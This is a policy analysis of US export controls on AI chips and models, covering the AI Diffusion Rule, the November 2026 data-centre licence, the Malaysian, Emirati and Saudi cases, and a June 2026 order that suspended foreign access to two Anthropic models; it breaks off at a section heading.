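Limits on chip sales to China achieve little if Chinese companies can buy or rent the same chips in Malaysia. The US government has tried twice to address this. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In November 2026 BIS replaced it with a narrower rule that covers foreign data centres and five countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Both rules also affect governments that have no dispute with the United States and only want chips for a national AI programme.

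### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists 18 allies in the top tier: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could deploy unlimited numbers of advanced chips within these countries. The bottom tier consisted of countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would refuse their license applications by default. The middle tier contained all other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

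BIS gave each middle-tier country an allowance of processing power equal to 49,901 H100s, or about 790 million TPP, which had to last until the end of 2027. CSIS estimates that the chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion. A country that chose the newer, more powerful B200 could have only about 22,000 chips. Small orders of up to 1,699 H100s, or the equivalent, needed no licence and did not count towards the total. A middle-tier company could also apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. To get it, the company had to meet strict security requirements and satisfy four American departments, which would look closely at its supply ties with China.

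Large cloud companies from the United States and the top tier could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres across the middle tier. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI compute at home and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore place 70,000 in Malaysia. BIS explained in its guidance that those chips would not count against Malaysia's national allowance. One American company could have brought more compute to Malaysia than all unauthorised buyers there could obtain under the allowance.

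The rule also controlled the parameters, or weights, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries, but published weights were exempt. The threshold was 40 times the compute that SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, so the rule would not have covered national models of that size. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls, so a middle-tier government that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia hardware might have needed Washington's permission to export it.

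### Why allies and industry objected

Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, but the rule put them in the middle tier, along with Greece and Portugal. This divided the European Union's single market. CSIS suspects that Washington was judging allies partly by whether their export controls and enforcement matched its own, the same test the MATCH Act uses.

Oracle objected more publicly than any other company, and one of its executives, Ken Glueck, published a series of posts against the rule. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken the company over the 7% limit.

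Malaysia had the most to lose from the caps because its data-centre capacity was growing so quickly. According to CSIS, it was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that, nearly a fifth, which gave Washington a reason to worry about who was using the chips.

CSIS also warned that middle-tier countries would resent a system designed to keep them a generation behind. It said they might build a less advanced AI industry together or turn to open-weight models, where Chinese developers are strong. Nobody can test this forecast, because the caps never applied. Chinese models have since appeared in several national programmes even without the caps, so American chip restrictions are at most one cause.

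### What non-enforcement left unclear

Exporters had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. The text, which contained more than the three tiers, remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. If BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could argue that BIS was not enforcing the relocated requirement either. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary might then be able to buy chips that its parent could not.

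BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply these buyers, wherever the buyers were located. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says this closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created, and another firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that the enforcement pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. The ambiguity had lasted a year by then, and Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end processors during that time.

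### Why renting a chip was not an export

The May guidance dealt with sales, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. Similarly, BIS did not consider a foreigner who used a program on an American server to have received an export, as long as they could not download the code.

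This distinction became hard to defend once companies could train frontier models on machines they didn't own. By the estimate cited earlier, Chinese companies are renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in 2026. BIS began to treat remote use as a concern in January, when it required Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen their remote customers.

The November rule narrows the 2009 position without abandoning it. Whether chips going into a data centre need a licence depends on who will use them, but BIS still does not license cloud services as such. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, because American export law counts a change in the use of a controlled item within a foreign country as a transfer.

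### The data-centre licence

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but covers the same kinds of chip as before. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will review applications case by case.

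Under American export law, knowledge of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the rule by avoiding questions. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The equivalent number of chips is:

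12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

At the speed SK Telecom eventually got from its H200s, the 760 chips in such a cluster would perform about 2 × 10²² operations a day. They could complete the training run planned for A.X K1 in about four months, but would need almost 14 years to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute to serve many customers or train a medium-sized model, but far too little to train a frontier model.

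The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as a unified whole. A company could apparently avoid it by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, for a total of 7,000 chips. This would work for inference, since each site can answer its own users, but it would be a poor way to train one large model. It would also be hard to expand, because a million H100s would need more than 1,300 sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

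An operator that starts below the limit must get a licence before a Chinese customer's use exceeds it. Operators of data centres already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators can't avoid the requirement by installing controlled chips in a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

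BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. Cloud companies often promise not to inspect their customers' workloads, and a customer has little reason to report a change in its own.

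Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains significant but contestable statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice could end up arguing with BIS over contracts it thought were lawful.

### Licences for five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", that is, of chips being sent on to a forbidden buyer. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

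Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, but companies from allied countries are not. A French or Japanese cloud company that builds a data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence for its chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let it apply for the same kind of general authorisation as its American rivals.

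The new rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, the national allowances and the control on model weights. Poland and Switzerland no longer face a cap. BIS has restored older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states, which have negotiated their own terms. It has also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the US government can extend licence requirements to another country without first establishing its authority over chips made in Taiwan.

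The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed one provision that could have helped safety regulators. It required large cloud companies with a general authorisation to notify the authorities when someone trained an advanced model. The November rule requires information about customers and their owners, but a company can comply without testing a model or publishing a safety framework.

### Two buyers in Malaysia

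Suppose Malaysia sets up a national cloud company, which orders 2,000 B200s (72 million TPP in total) to train a Malay-language model and run services for ministries. The company has no Chinese owners or customers, but its supplier still needs an American licence before shipping the chips, because the destination is Malaysia and the buyer is not American.

If an American cloud company orders the same 2,000 chips for a building next door, its supplier files a report and ships them. The national cloud has to go through licensing again each time it needs replacements or wants to expand, while the American company does not.

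Now suppose that each company wants to earn some money by renting spare capacity to a Chinese AI developer. The exemption for American buyers covers only the five-country licence, so the two face the same limit on Chinese customers:

| Use of the 2,000 B200s | Malaysian national cloud | American cloud in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian customers only | Licence needed to import the chips | No licence, but the exporter must report |
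| 300 chips rented to a Chinese AI developer (10.8 million TPP) | No additional licence | No licence |
| 400 chips rented to the same developer (14.4 million TPP) | Data-centre licence also needed | Data-centre licence needed |
| 400 chips running a Chinese shop's recommendations | No additional licence | No licence |

A Malaysian ministry can avoid the import licence by renting from the American company, which would probably be quicker and could still keep the data in Malaysia. But as with Amazon's sites in the country, only the territory would be Malaysian. The exemption makes it easiest to get the form of "sovereign" AI that gives the host government the least control.

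Partnerships with American suppliers do not necessarily solve this. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL has a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and cloud services. If YTL is the buyer, its chips would presumably need licences, because the requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A government could qualify by letting an American company own the facility, but ownership is one of the things a sovereign project is usually meant to secure.

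The rule could affect countries that try to design their own chips. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and are therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now left fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a licence to import AI chips. Under that wording, a start-up in Singapore could find it harder to have its design made in Taiwan.

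A licence requirement still allows exports with BIS approval, and BIS may approve ordinary public projects without much trouble. The Diffusion Rule would have been worse for a very large Malaysian project in one respect, because it capped the amount of compute, but a government could at least plan around a known cap. Case-by-case licensing gives officials in Washington more discretion, and they could use a pending licence as leverage in a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling.

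### Diversion and the Megaspeed inquiry

The American government justifies the data-centre licence largely on grounds of consistency. A Chinese company already needed permission to buy Nvidia's best chips for a site in Malaysia, but could rent thousands of the same chips there without it. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. In the rule itself, BIS also argues that rented compute could help train models for weapons development and cyber-espionage. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

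The argument for the five-country licences is that they would help prevent smuggling. The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company with Chinese origins, which Singapore's police confirmed in 2025 they were investigating. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that one of its executives, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These suspicions don't establish how many chips went missing, but they show why BIS would want to examine a buyer in Southeast Asia before the chips leave the factory, since investigators have to trace each server once a shipment has arrived.

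Politics probably influenced the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier in a scandal that also involved Megaspeed, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The announcement also came as Trump left for a meeting with Xi. BIS pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that the bureau did not fully control its own policy.

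The security case is stronger for the data-centre licence than for the exemption. The United States can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, so some preference makes sense. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of risk. A Malaysian ministry that uses its own chips in a guarded building is unlikely to smuggle them, yet it needs a licence while every American buyer is exempt. The Diffusion Rule's procedure for approving individual foreign companies was slow and demanding, but it gave careful buyers a way to earn easier access. A similar procedure in the new rule could reduce the harm to sovereign projects without helping companies that hide their owners.

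### First effects in Malaysia

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and depends on American chips to equip those data centres. Open defiance would also be risky because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system on countries that tolerate evasion.

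Johari also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the limits on services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government plans to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it has an official explanation (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It is reviewing past chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

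The financial effects are harder to attribute. On 13 November, three days before the announcement, Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quoted bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls must therefore have been responsible. After the rule came out, Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, found investors and lenders reassessing projects that relied on Chinese demand. Data centres and cloud computing had brought in 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. It won't be clear until at least the February deadline how many planned projects are dropped and how many operators replace their Chinese customers.

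On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules properly because it lacked records of who was importing the chips. He asked the United States for the names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Licence applications and exporters' reports go to BIS, so the new system will give Washington much better information about the chips in Malaysia than Malaysia has, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Sharing some of that information would help both governments catch smugglers and give Malaysia a reason to see the controls as something other than an American claim over its data centres.

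## Chips in exchange for conditions: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Malaysia is still asking the US government what the November rule requires of it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), one of the two largest disclosed spenders on sovereign AI, negotiated its own terms, and its government can now import American AI chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia has made a similar but less generous deal through HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company.

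### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, while Trump was visiting Abu Dhabi, the U.S. and UAE governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would be the largest such project outside the United States. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which will cost about $30 billion. The project's leader is G42, an Emirati company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

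According to Chavez (2025) in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, G42 pays for the campus and owns it, and its subsidiary Khazna probably builds the data centres. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies are expected to run the models and cloud services there. Chavez calls this hybrid sovereignty, because the host country owns the facility while American companies control much of what happens in it.

Under a preliminary agreement reached in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. American companies operating in the UAE would get 400,000 of these, and G42 would get the other 100,000.

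The first approval for G42 under the new partnership was much smaller. In November 2025 Washington allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or about 1.4% of the planned campus. The approval limits purchases and doesn't show how many chips have arrived.

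*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings were complete. They will provide 200 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 chips by the institute's estimate. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before normal use.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials will probably spread the other 4.8 gigawatts, planned for later phases, across the country and may put some facilities underground. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

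### What the UAE gave in return

G42 began to distance itself from China before the campus deal. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. Chavez describes these as voluntary decisions influenced by geopolitics.

Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, although both governments contributed to the negotiations. It commits the companies to follow American export law, tighten security and guard against diversion. A joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts. But the agreement appears to cover only the cloud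 environment that Microsoft runs in G42's data centres. Stargate UAE had no equivalent contract when Chavez reviewed it in October 2025.

In return for the campus, the UAE government agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Emirati money therefore helps expand computing capacity in the United States as well as in Abu Dhabi.

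Military help became part of the exchange in 2026. In July, BIS set out new terms for the UAE in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS's stated reasons included the country's "key role" in the war with Iran, its investment in the United States and its export control system. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the terms as a reward for the UAE's help in the war.

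### The July 2026 rule

The July rule lets Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies, and listed American companies and their subsidiaries import advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence. The Emirati companies are G42 and Core42 (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*). The American companies include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Since G42 no longer needs a licence, the limit of 35,000 chips presumably no longer applies to it.

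Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. The defence ministry can import chips without a licence, but a state-owned oil company has to apply for one or rent computing power from an approved company. BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that MGX transactions will still need individual review.

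G42 and Core42 have temporary approval, which expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. If they don't, they must apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. It could mean moving a headquarters, registering a new parent company in America or selling a controlling stake to Americans. A new registration might change little in practice, but with a sale the UAE would give up control of the company that leads its AI programme.

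The rule also moved the UAE into a group of countries, mostly NATO members and close allies, with easier access to some military and dual-use goods. Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only one in the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. BIS was willing to rely partly on Emirati controls because it has an officer in the country and works with the local authorities. Washington alone decides whether those controls are good enough, as with Dutch licences for ASML's machines.

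### HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which manages much of the state's wealth, launched HUMAIN in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The state oil company Aramco has since taken a 49% stake, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). HUMAIN builds data centres and develops Allam, an Arabic language model. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that the company is preparing for a possible stock market listing.

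HUMAIN has two arrangements with American suppliers. In an "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion, Amazon will run the cloud services on its own servers. HUMAIN will own and operate a separate network of data centres equipped with Nvidia chips, so Saudi Arabia will have more control there than the UAE is likely to have over most of Stargate UAE. Nvidia planned to deliver 18,000 GB300 chips as the first part of a 500-megawatt cluster. In the longer term, HUMAIN aims to build 6.6 gigawatts of capacity and to handle 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

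In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave HUMAIN the same allowance as G42, up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's later move to a more favoured export group, so HUMAIN still depends on licences. Less is public about what Saudi Arabia promised in return than about the UAE's commitments. Chavez expected the Saudi licences to prohibit Chinese technology and staff and to require American inspections, as in the UAE.

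TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported in August 2026 that a HUMAIN system with AMD's MI355X chips was already serving customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia. Buying from AMD makes HUMAIN less dependent on Nvidia, but both chip companies need the US government's permission to export.

In October HUMAIN announced a further 84 megawatts of AI capacity with Nvidia. This would take about 27,000 chips, with the first installations due by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will use 50 megawatts. That leaves about 40% of the new capacity for everyone else, including Saudi ministries and companies.

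A month later HUMAIN signed loans of up to $667 million with a Saudi state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million is for chips that will use some 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). HUMAIN is preparing electricity for up to 40 times as much capacity as the chip loan will fill. Building the power supply first is sensible because power lines last for decades while chips age within a few years, and because Saudi Arabia needs no foreign licence to build a substation.

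The figures for the two countries look very different at each stage:

| Stage | UAE campus | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 gigawatts (May 2025) | 6.6 gigawatts by 2030 (2025) |
| Approved by Washington | 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025), then licence-free imports for listed buyers (July 2026) | 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) |
| Built or financed | 200 megawatts built (December 2026) | Loan for 25 megawatts of chips (November 2026) |
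| Running | Commissioning only (December 2026) | AMD system (August 2026) |

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration wants to offer a standard version of these deals to other countries. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, and the Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026. American companies form a consortium, put together a package of chips, cloud services and models, and compete for federal support to sell it abroad. The companies must still comply with export controls and limits on who may use the technology.

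This extends the Gulf bargain to countries that can't finance a data centre as easily as Abu Dhabi can. The UAE negotiated directly with Washington and could offer investment and military cooperation, whereas most buyers will choose from packages that American companies have already assembled. Their main bargaining power will be the option of buying from China, but Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export.

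CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that under an American package, foreign partners would decide how to configure the AI systems and what rules govern their use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure would stay under American control or at least come from America. Many governments want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change the terms, so such a package may not reassure them.

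CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) proposes several ways to make the offer more attractive. The programme could subsidise confidential computing, which lets customers process data in the cloud without revealing it to the provider. It could favour bids with local partners, as when the Californian company MeetKai worked through Honduras's state telecoms company. It could also include open-weight models. These measures would protect a buyer's data and software, but the buyer would still need replacement chips from America.

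### Security conditions and safety conditions

The known conditions in the Gulf deals are mostly about keeping chips and model weights away from China:

| Condition | Where it appears | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks to exclude Chinese entities | Microsoft–G42 agreement | Prevent diversion |
| Isolated areas for chips and model weights | A measure Microsoft considered for G42 | Prevent theft |
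| No Chinese technology or staff | Expected in UAE and Saudi licences | Prevent theft and diversion |
| Logs, audits and American inspections | Expected in UAE and Saudi licences | Detect diversion |
| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | November 2025 approvals | Apparently theft and diversion |
| Only approved recipients and end users | July 2026 rule for the UAE | Prevent diversion |
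| General American limits on end uses, such as weapons | Apply even to approved UAE buyers | Prevent some misuse |

The last condition comes closest to a safety rule, because it limits what a buyer can do with the technology. But it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can help users carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The July rule loosened these limits by lifting some restrictions on missile-related uses in the UAE.

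Much of the detail is secret. The text of the Microsoft–G42 agreement is unpublished, and the Middle East Institute urged Washington to publish the requirements behind the November 2025 approvals. These documents could contain rules about testing, but while they remain secret, other countries can't copy any such rules or judge whether the Gulf states meet them.

Which safety checks apply to a model depends on who operates the data centre. If OpenAI runs a model in Abu Dhabi, its safety framework and tests should cover the model there as they do elsewhere. In its own data centres, however, HUMAIN could train or adapt a model that no American developer has tested. The known conditions would let American inspectors check that the chips were still in the building and that no Chinese company was using them, but would not require anyone to check what the new model could do.

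A safety condition could build on the existing system. An inspector with access to usage logs could ask whether a large training run had taken place and request the test results. CNAS proposes a similar condition for the export programme, which it says should promote only open-weight models that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. It justifies this on grounds of American national security. Gulf regulators would have more reason to trust the results if they could help choose the tests and see the full findings.

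### Influence or dependence

The best evidence that the UAE bought influence is that its terms for getting American chips have improved. In September 2024 Washington approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft operated. By November 2025 G42 could buy chips itself, and by July 2026 it no longer needed a licence. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system would end the arguments within the administration over licences for companies like G42. American companies also have a stake in continued exports, because they are due to receive most of the chips and run services for customers across the region.

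The UAE has gained influence over its own access to chips. It has become a valued customer and investor, which could help it when chips are scarce. But the known terms give the Emirati government no say in how American developers train or release their models, while Microsoft gained a seat on G42's board.

The evidence for dependence is stronger. Washington has asked for more at each stage, first for distance from Chinese suppliers, then for investment in American data centres, and now for G42 and Core42 to become American companies. The UAE also received more each time, so the deal has not simply got worse. But BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as export control law allows, and could tighten the terms in the same way.

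Access that depends on good relations with one administration may end when that administration leaves office. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the July rule partly because, she said, the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. She also cited reported concerns that technology could reach China. A future president who shared those concerns could remove G42 from the list, and the campus would then have to rely on the chips it already had or on the American companies operating there.

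Partnership with the United States has also brought physical risks. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. After Iran hit Amazon's sites, customers suffered severe banking and payment outages. CNAS says that Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. Owning local infrastructure did not keep services running, and the UAE now has to pay for air defences as well as chips.

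Saudi Arabia has less favourable terms than the UAE but has made fewer known concessions. If Washington demands more, it can delay buying more chips, and its new power lines could still serve other industries. However, HUMAIN would then fall behind its target for 2030. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states, so Saudi Arabia may eventually face the same choice about whether its national AI company should become American.

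*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that states without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. For the UAE, a useful guarantee would include a minimum notice period and a continued supply of replacement chips during a dispute. The July rule instead sets an expiry date for G42's access. G42 was supposed to make the UAE independent, but if it becomes American to keep its access, Washington will be able to regulate it more easily and the UAE will have given up some authority over it in exchange for chips.

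## The June 2026 order that cut off two American models abroad

A country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, but it can lose access within hours to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and initially made no exception for allies.

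### From the letter of 12 June to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

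On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick's department set a deadline of 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Officials were concerned that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

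Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available. Companies that used Fable 5 through a large cloud provider lost access at the same time, because it was Anthropic that had to comply with the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that customers usually had no contractual remedy.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", all of them American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could vet its few users. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it would initially release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

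Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for official tests. In September, Anthropic released successors on similar terms, with Fable 5.1 open to the public and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

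### An export licence for a running service

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the government privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, without first having to publish a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department often sends these letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

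The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

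BIS had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, which someone can copy and take abroad, but a Fable 5 user never receives the weights. American law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

Treating the use of an online model as an export was also new, since BIS's earlier advice had excluded remote use of software. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. The government's best reply is probably that a model's answer can itself contain dangerous technical information. Mayer Brown considers a narrow reading of the letter along these lines, in which BIS was targeting the models' offensive capabilities and not claiming authority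 over AI models in general.

The breadth of the order is harder to defend. The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, whatever they used the model for. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) found it plausible that the government had the authority, but said the facts were unclear.

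Because Lutnick withdrew the order so soon, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. The November rule on foreign data centres doesn't settle the question either, because it covers chips, not models. A future commerce secretary could therefore send a similar letter, and its recipient would again have to choose between obeying at once and risking penalties while a court considered the case.

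### How allies and companies reacted

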